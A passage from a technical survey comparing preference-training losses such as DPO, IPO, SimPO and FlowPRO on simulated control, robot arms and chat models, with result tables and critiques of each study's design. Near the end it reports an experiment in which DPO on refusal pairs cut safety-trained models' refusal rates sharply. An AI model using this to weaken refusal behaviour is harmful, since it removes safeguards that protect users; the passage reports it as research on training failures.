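where $\bar{D}$ adds up the discounted KL divergences between the two policies over the states that $\pi_b$ would visit next. In practice, they approximate $\bar D$ by averaging $\log(\pi_b/\pi_\theta)$ over the next few recorded actions. In this form, the recorded policy's log-likelihoods are fixed numbers that shift the margin, just as $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ does in DPO. PPL in effect gives every segment its own reference, and it becomes a form of DPO if one reference policy produced all the data. The approximation also counts the log-likelihoods of later actions up to twice.

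PPL and CPL performed about equally on the original MetaWorld data. Cho and colleagues then made new datasets for the same six tasks, some from one policy with a success rate of about 50% and others from a mixture of that policy and one that succeeded 20% of the time. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates in percent were:

| New data | Supervised | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
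| One policy, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Two policies, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Two policies, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

CPL scored below supervised training in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. On Bin Picking with one policy and dense comparisons, it succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% in the rerun on the original data. Because this drop occurred with a single policy, the mixture of policies cannot explain it.

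The two studies also differed in other ways. Hejna and colleagues cut recordings short after a success, whereas Cho and colleagues kept them whole, which probably produced many pairs of nearly equal segments. Cho and colleagues also did not retrain the oracle on the recordings, so their labels may have been noisier. Their settings list dropout, a safeguard against memorising training data, only for the rerun of CPL, although Hejna and colleagues had found that it helped every method. CPL's collapse therefore fits the earlier account of mislabelled pairs and memorisation at least as well as it fits the argument about mixed policies.

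The preference labels give another reason to doubt that argument. Cho and colleagues generated them by the same procedure as Hejna and colleagues, which adds up advantages under the best policy. CPL's model of the rater uses exactly this sum, so PPL's lead cannot come from a more accurate model of the rater. It more likely comes from the extra terms in PPL's loss. To test the policy labels, Cho and colleagues replaced each recorded policy with a deterministic one that always takes the recorded action, which removes the segment-specific offset. Performance fell only slightly on data from one policy, but much more on data from two. A reference therefore seems most useful when it describes the policy that produced the segment.

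CPL itself remains in use. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses it to train on labels for pairs of segments, including labels for ties.

### Segments without continuous actions

In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with DPO and IPO on control tasks with discrete actions, where densities and overshooting do not arise. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and RiverSwim, in which a swimmer moves against a current that sometimes pushes it back. The networks used a softmax over a few actions, as a language model does over tokens.

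Both losses did worse than PSPL, the method Agnihotri and colleagues propose. PSPL starts from the same kind of offline preferences, then repeatedly tries out two policies and has the rater compare them. It also estimates how the environment responds to actions, and uses estimates of how consistent the rater is and how well the rater knows the true reward. These are large advantages, so the gap is weak evidence about the DPO and IPO formulas. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that online learning is necessary to find the best policy.

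A related result suggests that poor coverage is part of the reason. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) compares DPO and IPO with an online method on a bandit problem. There too, online learning was needed when the reference policy was far from the best one. Each episode in a bandit problem is a single choice, so segment structure cannot explain why online learning was needed.

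In theory, comparing segments can make the losses behave differently even without continuous actions. With discrete actions too, segments can start from different points, have consequences after they end, and leave it unclear which step deserves credit. The same problems can arise in text when raters compare stretches of conversation that began differently. Continuous actions add the problems of unbounded densities and overshooting.

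The experiments do not show how much segments and continuous actions each contribute. The CPL and PPL studies use both throughout, and the studies with discrete actions change the amount and source of the data along with the loss. A direct test would use one loss and the same recordings, and vary only whether the actions are continuous or binned and whether the pairs compare single steps or 64-step segments.

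## Robot manipulation: preference training of token, diffusion and flow policies

Robot arms come closer than walking robots to a direct test of the effect of continuous actions, because researchers train both token and continuous policies on the same tasks. These policies have usually already learned the task by imitation, so preference training has to remove the remaining failures or make the robot favour one way of doing the task over another.

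### Token policies and their pairs

DPO carries over to a token-based VLA almost unchanged. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, so the log-likelihood of an action is a sum of seven token log-probabilities. A run of 200 steps has 1,400 tokens, about as many as a long chatbot reply. GRAPE, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, sums the log-ratios of policy to reference over a whole run and puts the difference between two runs into the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues note that with this approach, long runs take up so much memory that training has to skip some of their states.

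Preference pairs are harder to collect for robots than for language models. A chatbot can write two replies to a prompt in seconds, but a robot has to make both attempts from the same starting position, and someone has to rank them. GRAPE needs fresh runs from the policy and expert-designed rules for ranking them. Xia and colleagues' action preference optimisation relies on a person who assists the robot and corrects its failures.

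Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid new runs. They first measured how much OpenVLA relies on its camera by computing the KL divergence between its token probabilities for the real image and for a heavily distorted copy. The divergence was larger in successful runs than in failed ones. To strengthen this reliance, they draw the paths that points in the scene will follow over the next few frames on each recorded image, so the image indicates the right actions. Each preference pair has the recorded action sequence as the winner and a sequence from another example in the same training batch as the loser.

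These labels are almost always correct, but the losing actions are easy to reject because an action from a different scene rarely resembles a mistake the policy would make. The policy then goes through a further stage of imitation on ordinary images, where it also learns to match the internal representations of the DPO-trained model. OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of manipulation tasks, rose by 3.15%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a version with continuous actions, Chen and colleagues changed only the final stage. Its average number of completed tasks on another benchmark, CALVIN, rose from 3.87 to 4.02. This method applies preference training to a continuous policy without computing the likelihood of a continuous action. The gains come from the whole procedure, so they are weak evidence about the effect of DPO alone.

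### The same loss on tokens and on flows

Liu applied DPO to both OpenVLA and π0.5, a VLA that generates continuous actions by flow matching. For each LIBERO suite, Liu sampled about 200 pairs from the imitation-trained policy with increasing amounts of noise in the actions. DPO used exact log-likelihoods for OpenVLA, which outputs action tokens, and the flow-matching error as a surrogate for π0.5. The table gives success rates in percent, first as the models' developers published them, then from Liu's rerun of the same models, and then after DPO.

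| Suite | OpenVLA, published | OpenVLA, rerun | OpenVLA, DPO | π0.5, published | π0.5, rerun | π0.5, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7 | 72 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Object | 88.4 | 56 | 76.0 | 98.2 | 98 | 98 |
| Goal | 79.2 | 70 | 78.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long-horizon | 53.7 | 53 | 64.0 | 92.4 | 94 | 94 |
| Mean | 76.5 | 62.8 | 73.2 | 96.9 | 98 | 98 |

Liu reports that DPO improved the flow policy, π0.5, by 1.15 percentage points relative to the published scores. When Liu reran the untrained policy, it matched the trained one in every suite, and each failed four of 200 trials. The experiment therefore shows that DPO with the surrogate did not harm π0.5, but provides no evidence that it helped. With only four failures to remove, a benefit would have been hard to detect.

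The token policy's gain of 10.4 points has the opposite problem, because its rerun was much weaker than the published model. Even after DPO, OpenVLA scored below the published figures in three of the four suites. Liu attributes the weak rerun to decoding at a temperature of 1.0, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If so, part of the gain could come from DPO concentrating probability on the likeliest tokens, so that the policy draws unlikely ones less often.

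The choice of random seed may also have inflated the gain. Liu tested the untrained OpenVLA with one simulator seed and the trained one with three. Another trained version, which differed only in the type of adapter (the small set of added weights that training adjusts), scored 62% on the Object suite with the first seed and 75% with the other two. With the first seed alone, that version improved on the untrained model by an average of 4.75 points. The 53% baseline in the long-horizon suite is also hard to explain, because 50 trials can only give an even percentage.

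Only the long-horizon result exceeds both baselines, by about 10 points. It is the best sign here that DPO itself improved the token policy. The long-horizon suite also has the most failures to correct.

### Several losses on one obstacle course

Vatsa and colleagues used preferences to choose between ways of completing a task. They tested RoDiF, their loss that allows for a share of wrong labels, on five simulated tasks with diffusion policies. In Avoid, the arm has to reach a finish line past six obstacles, and the preferred route is on the left. In three other tasks, the arm pushes two blocks to their targets, sorts blocks or stacks three blocks, and the preference concerns the order of the blocks. In the fifth, the arm pushes a hollow box into position, and the preference concerns whether it pushes from inside.

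The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way, in percent.

| Task | Before preference training | RoDiF, clean | RoDiF, 20% flips | RoDiF, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Pushing | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sorting | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Aligning the box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stacking | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Ordinary DPO with otherwise identical settings did about as well as RoDiF on clean labels, then fell further behind as the flip rate rose to 40%. But RoDiF had information that DPO lacked. On Avoid and Pushing, Vatsa and colleagues set RoDiF's upper estimate of the share of wrong labels to 0 for clean data, 0.3 for 20% flips and 0.4 for 30% flips. On the other three tasks, they kept the estimate at 0.45, which is closer to using the method without knowing the flip rate.

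The flips are also less harmful because every winning run was paired with every losing run before individual pairs were flipped at random. On Avoid, 20 winners and 20 losers gave 400 pairs. At a flip rate of 30%, only about 2% of winners appear as the loser in more than half of their pairs, so the wrong labels mostly average out. If each run had appeared in only one pair, training would have pushed the policy away from 30% of the good runs.

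CPO, IPO and SimPO appear in only one comparison. It almost certainly uses the Avoid task, because its RoDiF scores match those on Avoid. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the share of runs that took the preferred side, both in percent.

| Loss | Clean | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88 / 88 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 84 |
| CPO | 76 / 69 | 77 / 70 | 78 / 71 |
| IPO | 65 / 63 | 49 / 47 | 69 / 58 |
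| SimPO | 43 / 43 | 10 / 9 | 27 / 21 |

SimPO collapsed with flipped labels, but it also did poorly when every label was correct. The policy succeeded 78% of the time before preference training, and SimPO removed nearly half of those successes. It did learn the preference, since all of its successful runs seem to have gone left. When it failed, the arm mostly didn't finish the task, rather than finishing on the wrong side. This fits the overshoot in the one-motor calculation, since losers here differ from winners in a consistent direction.

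CPO learned most of the preference while keeping the original success rate. The share of runs on the preferred side rose from 20% to about 70%, and roughly nine in ten successful runs took that side. CPO's supervised term therefore did not prevent steering on this task, and the results do not support Vatsa and colleagues' view that CPO was hard to steer.

CPO, IPO and SimPO rank in the same order as on Ant when 30% of the labels are flipped, but with clean labels the order is the reverse of Ant's, where SimPO came first. This weakens any claim that SimPO is a good choice for robots whenever the labels are reliable.

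Several scores rise with more flips, which suggests that the comparison is noisy. IPO succeeded 49% of the time at 20% flips and 69% at 30%. If each figure comes from 100 test runs, as elsewhere on Avoid, its standard error from testing is about 5 points, too small to easily explain the 20-point difference. Results may also vary between training runs, but Vatsa and colleagues don't report that spread for these losses.

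The RoDiF paper also does not describe how the three baselines were tuned, although its tests show that tuning matters a great deal on this task. With $\beta = 1$, RoDiF kept its original behaviour. With very small values of $\beta$, its updates were so aggressive that the arm collided with obstacles. SimPO's failures look similar, so a different setting might have prevented some of them.

### Corrections on a two-armed robot

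Wu and colleagues tested preference losses on a physical two-armed robot. It had to insert cosmetic containers into a holder, cap a pen in mid-air, plug a USB lamp into a power strip, and pack a pen into a soft pencil case with a zip. The robot must place the containers to within a centimetre and the lamp's plug to within a millimetre.

Wu and colleagues get their preference pairs from an operator who watches the robot. When the robot is about to fail, the operator stops it, the robot moves back to an earlier position, and the operator restores the scene and demonstrates the right movement. The failed stretch is the loser and the demonstration is the winner. This solves the problem of getting two attempts from the same starting point, but the attempts visit different states as soon as they separate. For states on the failed path, Wu and colleagues construct a winning action that follows a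 smooth curve back to the demonstrated path. For states on the demonstrated path, they have no losing action, so they use the same action as both winner and loser.

FlowPRO combines a supervised term with PRO, the version of DPO with a regulariser that keeps each action's likelihood near its reference value. Training ran for three rounds, each using 30 to 89 preference pairs per task. The table gives the final success rates, in percent, of policies trained from π0.5.

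| Training | Containers | Pen cap | USB lamp | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of corrections (DAgger) | 86 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| The same, with FlowPRO's mix of data | 93 | 92 | 89 | 87 |
| Conditioning on good or bad actions (π0.6*) | 92 | 94 | 93 | 88 |
| FlowPRO's loss on whole runs | 95 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| FlowPRO | 99 | 99 | 95 | 93 |

Each figure averages three training runs with 100 tests each. FlowPRO also came first on every task when training started from an older model, π0. Averaged over both models, it beat the version that compares whole robot runs by 4.75 points. That version adds up log-ratios over a run, as GRAPE does, but uses FlowPRO's loss instead of DPO. The difference therefore suggests that comparing individual states helps, but it does not show how well GRAPE itself would do.

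Wu and colleagues compared the losses on the container task only, after one round of training. They tested each policy 100 times with objects in familiar positions and 100 times with objects in positions absent from the original demonstrations.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term only | 90% | 75% |
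| PRO | 88% | 81% |
| PRO with a supervised term (FlowPRO) | 94% | 91% |

Plain DPO nearly destroyed the policy. The margin between the implicit rewards of winning and losing actions stayed positive throughout, but the reward of the winning actions fell to around −100. With the settings Wu and colleagues used, this corresponds to an increase of about 57 in the flow-matching error on those actions, so the policy had become far worse at producing the corrections it was supposed to learn. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the margin, not on the absolute value of either reward.

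PRO's formula is DPO's plus a regulariser, so comparing the two with and without a supervised term isolates the regulariser's effect. Without the supervised term, the regulariser adds 75 points in familiar positions and 76 in new ones. With the supervised term, it adds 7 points in familiar positions, which could be chance, and 21 in new ones, which is almost four standard errors.

Neither comparison explains why the regulariser helps. When the winner and loser are the same action, the two terms in the DPO margin cancel and the preference part of the loss has no gradient. Such pairs from the original demonstrations make up at least a fifth of each batch, and states on the corrected paths add more. The regulariser still pulls the error on these pairs back towards the reference value. It may therefore help by keeping the policy from overfitting to a few dozen corrections, as well as by stopping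 the error on losing actions from growing. Applying the regulariser only to pairs with two different actions would separate these effects.

Plain DPO is also a weak baseline because of the identical pairs. It learned nothing from the demonstrations or from states on the corrected paths, which every other loss in the table could use. Its collapse may therefore be due to the missing data as well as the loss. PRO without a supervised term is a better test of whether a preference loss can work without imitation, and it still succeeded 81% of the time in new positions.

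The settings may also favour the full loss. DPO with a supervised term used FlowPRO's weights, and Wu and colleagues do not report tuning them for this baseline. It scored slightly below imitation alone, although the differences of 3 and 5 points could be due to chance. A smaller weight on the preference term might have changed this result.

### When a preference term ruins a flow policy

*DEFLECT*, by Zhu and colleagues, found almost the same collapse as on the two-armed robot. It studies VLAs that compute their next actions while the robot is still moving, so the actions are based on an outdated image. The method generates the winning action sequence from a later recorded observation and the losing one from an earlier observation, then trains the policy to prefer the winner given only the input it would have in use. Nobody executes the two sequences to check which works better, so the label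 is a plausible guess about quality.

On Kinetix, a set of 12 fast simulated control tasks, the starting policy succeeded 86.8% of the time and the full method 89.2%. Without the supervised term, success fell to 15.1%. The full method gives the preference term a weight of only 0.02, against 1 for the supervised term. But Zhu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that largely ignores the overall scale of a loss, so the small preference term could produce full-sized updates once the supervised term was removed. This helps to explain why success fell so far.

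Liu also trained a flow policy with DPO and no supervised term, yet its success rate stayed at 98%, perhaps because the training was short. Liu made 500 updates with one pair each and adjusted only small adapters. A single round in Wu and colleagues' study had 25,000 updates with 20 examples each, or 1,000 times as many examples in total. Liu's result therefore does not show that plain DPO is safe for flow policies in longer training.

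Diffusion policies can fail in the same way. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, found that DPO was unstable when they repeatedly collected new pairs and retrained, because training could lower the loss by spoiling the losers. They limited the loser's contribution:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w + \min(\Delta_l, \kappa)]\big) + \lambda\,S\big(\max(\Delta_l - \kappa, 0)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the fall in error on the winner relative to the reference, $\Delta_l$ is the rise in error on the loser, and $S$ is a smooth penalty. With $\kappa = 0.02$, increasing the loser's error by more than 0.02 no longer reduces the loss, and the penalty discourages it.

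This repair made DPO much more stable but probably also limited what it could learn. With $\beta = 1$ and average errors well below 1, the logistic weight stays close to 0.5. Once the loser reaches its cap, the remaining gradient is close to that of imitating the winners, scaled by half. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, which allows another small push away from the losers.

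Settings from one of these studies are of little use in another without knowing how each computes the error. Zhu and colleagues sum the squared errors over every number in an action sequence. Averaging them instead would divide the margin by 350 for the π0.5 policy they used on LIBERO, so the same $\beta$ would have a much weaker effect.

### What the losing actions add

If a supervised term is needed to keep the policy working, most of the improvement might come from imitating better actions. Zhu and colleagues tested this directly on GR00T N1.7, a VLA that averaged 74.2% success on LIBERO with delayed actions. All the versions in the table keep the original imitation term.

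| Training | Average success | Success at the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 74.2% | 50.4% |
| More imitation of the demonstrations | 78.7% | 62.3% |
| Imitation of the winning actions as well | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| Preference term, correct labels | 85.8% | 73.1% |
| Preference term, random labels | 75.1% | 53.2% |
| Preference term, reversed labels | 62.1% | 36.5% |

The preference term beat further imitation of the demonstrations by about 7 points on average. Adding the winners as imitation targets, without using any losers, achieved 4.2 of those points. The contrast with losers added the other 2.9 points on average, and 7.4 points at the longest delay. At the shortest delay, imitating the winners worked better than the preference term. The losers therefore helped most when the actions were most out of date and the winner and loser differed most.

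Training with random labels left the policy with almost exactly its starting performance, with similar success rates at every delay, as the earlier calculation predicts. When half of the labels are wrong, the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which is the reference policy's margin. The preference term then restrains the supervised term and cancels most of the benefit of further imitation. Reversed labels hurt performance more, even though the supervised term still had correct targets.

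On the two-armed robot, losing actions also seem to help. Averaged over both models and all four tasks, FlowPRO scored 6.75 points higher than imitation of the corrections with the same mix of data. FlowPRO also uses a regulariser, so the losing actions may not account for the whole gain. In the ablation, adding ordinary DPO to the supervised term produced no measurable gain.

How much a contrast helps also depends on whether the policy can already produce the desired behaviour. Rho and colleagues tested this with their own method, PrefPI, which does not use a margin. It trains one version of the policy on all successful runs and another on the preferred ones, then moves from the first prediction past the second. For a flow policy, the velocity is

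$$v = v_{\text{all}} + w\,(v_{\text{preferred}} - v_{\text{all}})$$

With $w = 1$, the robot imitates the preferred runs. Rho and colleagues used $w = 5$ for π0.5, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions. The robot then produces new runs, and a user selects the best ones for the next round.

The methods were compared on simulated arms with diffusion policies. When the goal was only to succeed more often, and the starting policy succeeded about half the time, imitating the preferred runs did about as well as PrefPI. When users wanted movements that the starting policy almost never made, such as moving a can much farther, imitation barely changed the behaviour. The capped DPO loss changed it more than imitation did, but always less than PrefPI.

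The aim in these tasks is to go past the best recorded action, so the overshoot that probably ruined SimPO on the obstacle course could be useful. However, it can also lower the success rate. When PrefPI trained an arm to take a wider detour towards an object, success fell to about 30%. The starting policy for this task had almost no variety in its movements. In a controlled test with π0.5, a starting policy trained on more varied demonstrations reached a height of about 24 cm with more than 85% success, while one trained on less varied demonstrations reached only 20 cm with about 50% success.

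Rho and colleagues also ran PrefPI on a real arm, where training on 150 labelled runs raised the height at which the arm carried a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on three real tasks. In one, the robot placed a cup on a moving conveyor and picked it up again in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 for the starting policy. Neither study compared preference losses on the real robots, and Zhu and colleagues did not test on them whether more imitation alone would have given the same gain.

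Wu and colleagues' container task is the only comparison of preference losses on a physical robot among these studies. It covers DPO and PRO, each with and without a supervised term, and all four variants use a reference policy. The only comparison among CPO, IPO and SimPO used the simulated obstacle course, and none of these comparisons included ORPO or either version of SLiC-HF. These studies contain no hardware test that compares a reference-free loss with one that uses a reference, compares a logistic loss with a squared or hinge loss, or uses deliberately flipped labels.

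## Language models: the same losses on text, and a test of transfer from simulation

Comparisons of preference losses on text cover more losses and models than the robot studies, but nobody knows the true reward of a reply. Instead, a judge, usually a larger language model, reads two replies and picks one, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The score therefore depends on the judge's preferences and the length of the replies as well as on the loss.

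### Summaries in 2024

Calandriello and colleagues compared IPO, DPO and the normalised SLiC by using each to train a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise news articles. Training was online, so the policy wrote two new summaries of each article as it trained, and a separate preference model estimated the probability that one was better. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the trained policies' summaries. IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against DPO and the same share against SLiC. DPO and SLiC tied, with DPO winning 49.3%.

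The preference model supplies a probability, so DPO has a finite optimum here, as IPO does. IPO's usual advantage, a finite target when labels are unanimous, therefore does not explain this result. At the study's best settings, the optimal margin for a pair with a 90% preference is 0.40 under IPO and 0.44 under DPO. At 99%, the margins are 0.49 and 0.92, so IPO may have gained by moving less on near-certain pairs. SLiC did best at the largest constant tested, so a wider search might have improved it.

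All three losses use a reference and none has a supervised term, so the study isolates the effect of the loss's shape. IPO also scored higher than DPO on clean Ant data, but only by 90 points, with a standard error of about 73.

### Chat benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared all six losses on AlpacaEval 2, where models answer 805 prompts and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with its own. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate and then the raw win rate, both as percentages. Length control adjusts statistically for the judge's bias towards long replies. Both Llama columns use the same starting model, but their preference labels come from different reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM.

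| Loss | Llama-3-8B, PairRM | Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 / 22.6 | 22.9 / 22.6 | 7.5 / 4.5 | 18.0 / 15.1 |
| SimPO | 43.5 / 38.6 | 50.7 / 45.7 | 21.8 / 21.6 | 32.8 / 33.8 |
| DPO | 39.0 / 37.4 | 46.6 / 46.0 | 15.1 / 13.6 | 25.4 / 22.7 |
| IPO | 35.9 / 35.5 | 48.0 / 43.5 | 11.5 / 9.5 | 19.8 / 19.0 |
| CPO | 28.1 / 31.4 | 32.7 / 35.1 | 11.3 / 10.1 | 25.1 / 30.5 |
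| ORPO | 27.0 / 26.4 | 35.7 / 32.3 | 15.1 / 12.8 | 24.2 / 23.9 |
| SLiC-HF, original | 27.9 / 28.3 | 32.6 / 28.7 | 11.2 / 8.9 | 23.1 / 22.4 |

SimPO has the highest length-controlled score in every column. With Llama, all three losses without a supervised term score higher than all three with one. In the ArmoRM column, SimPO, IPO, DPO and ORPO rank in the same order as on Ant's mixed-quality data, and CPO and SLiC-HF rank below them in both cases. SimPO does well on chat but collapses on Ant with 30% flips, and this difference therefore seems to come more from the flipped labels than from the change from text to robots.

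The pattern is weaker with Mistral. IPO comes last of the six on the instruct model, and ORPO ties with DPO on the base model. The supervised term may have done poorly with Llama because Meng and colleagues, who built these datasets, sampled the replies from the starting model, and a model learns little from imitating its own replies. But the Mistral instruct data was built the same way, and there CPO and ORPO finish within 1.2 points of DPO.

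Small gaps in the table mean little. Kim and colleagues list scores from earlier papers for the same losses with the ArmoRM labels. In their list DPO scores 48.2 and IPO 46.8, but Jang and colleagues report 46.6 for DPO and 48.0 for IPO. What should be the same untrained Llama model scores 26.0 in one study and 22.9 in the other. Sampling 805 prompts is enough by itself to give a standard error of about 1.7 points. Large gaps are more consistent, since DPO leads CPO by about 14 points in both studies.

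The choice of labels can matter more than the choice among the leading losses. Switching the labels from PairRM to ArmoRM raised IPO by 12.1 points and DPO by 7.6, enough to reverse their order. The SLiC-HF scores in the ArmoRM column may reflect a copying error, because they match those of another loss, RRHF, to within 0.1 points on all five measures in the study.

Controlling for reply length also changes the ranking. On the Mistral instruct model, CPO beats DPO by 7.8 points in raw win rate but loses by 0.3 points once length is controlled. Length can't have this effect in Ant, because every run lasts 1,000 steps.

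Tuning also favours some losses over others. Jang and colleagues list 18 combinations of settings for SimPO, which take 27 hours on 16 GPUs, and three settings for DPO, which take six hours. SimPO's scores changed a lot when they varied its target margin between 0.3 and 1.4. A loss tried with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score, so part of SimPO's lead may come from the search. Separate tuning had already reversed the comparison between DPO and ORPO on Ant.

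Preference training can also damage abilities that a chat judge doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 51.2% after DPO and to 56.6% after SimPO. On a test of general knowledge, it fell from 62.4% to 58.1% after DPO and to 54.6% after SimPO. So SimPO leads on chat but is not better on every measure. The study dates from 2026, but its models have seven or eight billion parameters and came out in 2023 and 2024, so the ranking may not hold for today's much stronger models.

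### Weakening or replacing the reference

Calandriello and colleagues varied the constant that controls how closely the policy is kept to its reference. IPO and DPO behaved alike when the constant was small, but IPO's score fell much faster as the constant increased, as the formulas predict. With the constant at 10, IPO's optimal margin is at most 0.05, while DPO's is 0.46 for a pair with a 99% preference. The sweep shows how much change each loss allows, but it doesn't show what happens without a reference.

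Two earlier results concern removal. Agarwal and colleagues found that summaries got slightly worse without the reference under a squared loss, and Yuan, Yu and colleagues improved chat scores by ignoring the reference whenever it favoured the loser. Jang and colleagues replace it altogether. Their method, IRPO, trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $d(x,y)$ that a reply is a winner rather than a loser. The loss is DPO with $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ replaced by

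$$\log\frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)} - \log\frac{d(x,y_l)}{1-d(x,y_l)}$$

This offset is large when the winner is easy to recognise, so such pairs need a larger margin before the loss becomes small. In effect, IRPO gives each pair its own version of SimPO's target margin.

Compared with DPO, IRPO changed the length-controlled win rate by +1.0, +1.7, −2.2 and +2.7 points in the four columns. Its raw win rate rose by as much as 15.4 points, but most of that gain came from longer replies. When Jang and colleagues divided the log-likelihoods by length on the Mistral instruct model, the raw win rate dropped from 38.1% to 29.4%, while the length-controlled rate stayed at 28%.

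These small effects fit the prediction that a competent reference makes only a modest difference. They also fit the results on Ant's clean data, where SimPO, IPO and DPO finished close together. The problems with DPO and IPO on Hopper did not appear here, because Hopper started from a random network, whereas all of these language models could already write.

### Flipped labels and near-ties

SimPO's collapse under flipped labels recurs on text, but in a milder form. When Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, SimPO left Llama worse than its starting model, while DPO still improved it. But with Mistral, performance fell about equally under both losses.

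DPO withstands flipped labels better on text than on Ant. With 30% of labels flipped on Ant, it scored below the agent it was supposed to improve. On text, besides the Llama result, Liang and colleagues found that DPO lost only about eight points with Mistral when 40% of labels were flipped. Shorter training on text may explain some of the difference, since the Ant policies went through their pairs 12 times and had more opportunity to memorise wrong labels. These comparisons do not test whether the protection that CPO and ORPO showed on Ant carries over to text, because neither DPO nor SimPO has a supervised term.

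Many text pairs also resemble Ant's mixed-quality data. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, point out that GPT-4 rated both replies equally in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. Their loss is a weighted sum of three terms: imitation of the winner, a contrast between the replies and a penalty on the loser. The weights depend on the ratings, so the policy only imitates the winner if both replies are good and equal, and only learns to avoid the loser if both are bad.

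Nath and colleagues report that their method outperforms ORPO and SimPO on instruction following and summarisation with the small model Phi-3-mini. The method uses absolute ratings, which preference labels do not contain, so the gain does not come from the loss formula alone. The method does, however, reduce the problem that the supervised term has when both replies in a pair are bad.

### When preferred replies become less likely

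Razin and colleagues measured likelihood displacement in the simplest case, where each training run uses one prompt and one-word replies. They trained three models with DPO and recorded how far the preferred word's probability fell during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of the preferred word |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
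| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

The fall in probability was harmless when the probability shifted to another spelling of the same word, as happened when training favoured "Yes" over "No". When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, the probability often shifted to words with the opposite meaning. For example, training Llama to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

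For longer replies, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the fall. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal state vectors over the positions in the winner and the loser. The score is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the earlier condition on gradients. Razin and colleagues sorted chat pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The winners' likelihood rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell further as the score increased in the others. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the fall. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target margin does not prevent displacement.

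They then showed that displacement can make a model less safe. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each model write two replies to every request, and labelled refusals as better. Training with DPO should have increased refusals, but on the training prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts.

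In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and probability moved to replies that complied. Adding a supervised term stopped the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals well above the level reached with that term.

The supervised term helped in both domains, since it also rescued DPO on the two-armed robot. But the failures seem to differ, because the robot could no longer do the task, while the language models stopped showing the behaviour the labels favoured.

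The effect of similar pairs carries over less clearly. On Ant, DPO still beat imitation when half the pairs compared runs by the same agent, perhaps because chance decided the winner in those pairs and their pushes cancelled out. But when Razin and colleagues broke ties at random in the refusal experiment, refusals still fell about as much.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, tracked displacement over time in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Under DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely, then less likely, and probability moved to two responses absent from the data. Stopping early can therefore hide the displacement, and 500 passes through the data exaggerate it compared with ordinary language-model training.

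Their remedy, Flex-DPO, gives the loser a smaller $\beta$ than the winner, similar to how Hejna and colleagues reduced the loser's weight in control tasks. With the winner's $\beta$ at 0.1, performance on writing poems stopped improving consistently once the loser's $\beta$ fell below 0.08. Flex-DPO beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on mathematics problems, so reducing the loser's influence helps on text as well as in control.

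### The transfer test

Alfano and colleagues applied their findings from Ant directly to language models. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on two datasets of about 7,000 pairs, DPO-Mix and Capybara. The models answered the AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compared the answers with GPT-4's.

The main candidate was their hand-written loss, temporally-aware mirror preference optimisation (TA-MPO), which moves from imitation to SimPO during training. They tried three schedules for the weight $\alpha(t)$ on the preference term: $t$, $t^2$ and the S-shaped curve $\sigma(20(t-0.75))$, where $t$ is the fraction of training completed. The text columns give raw and length-controlled win rates in percent.

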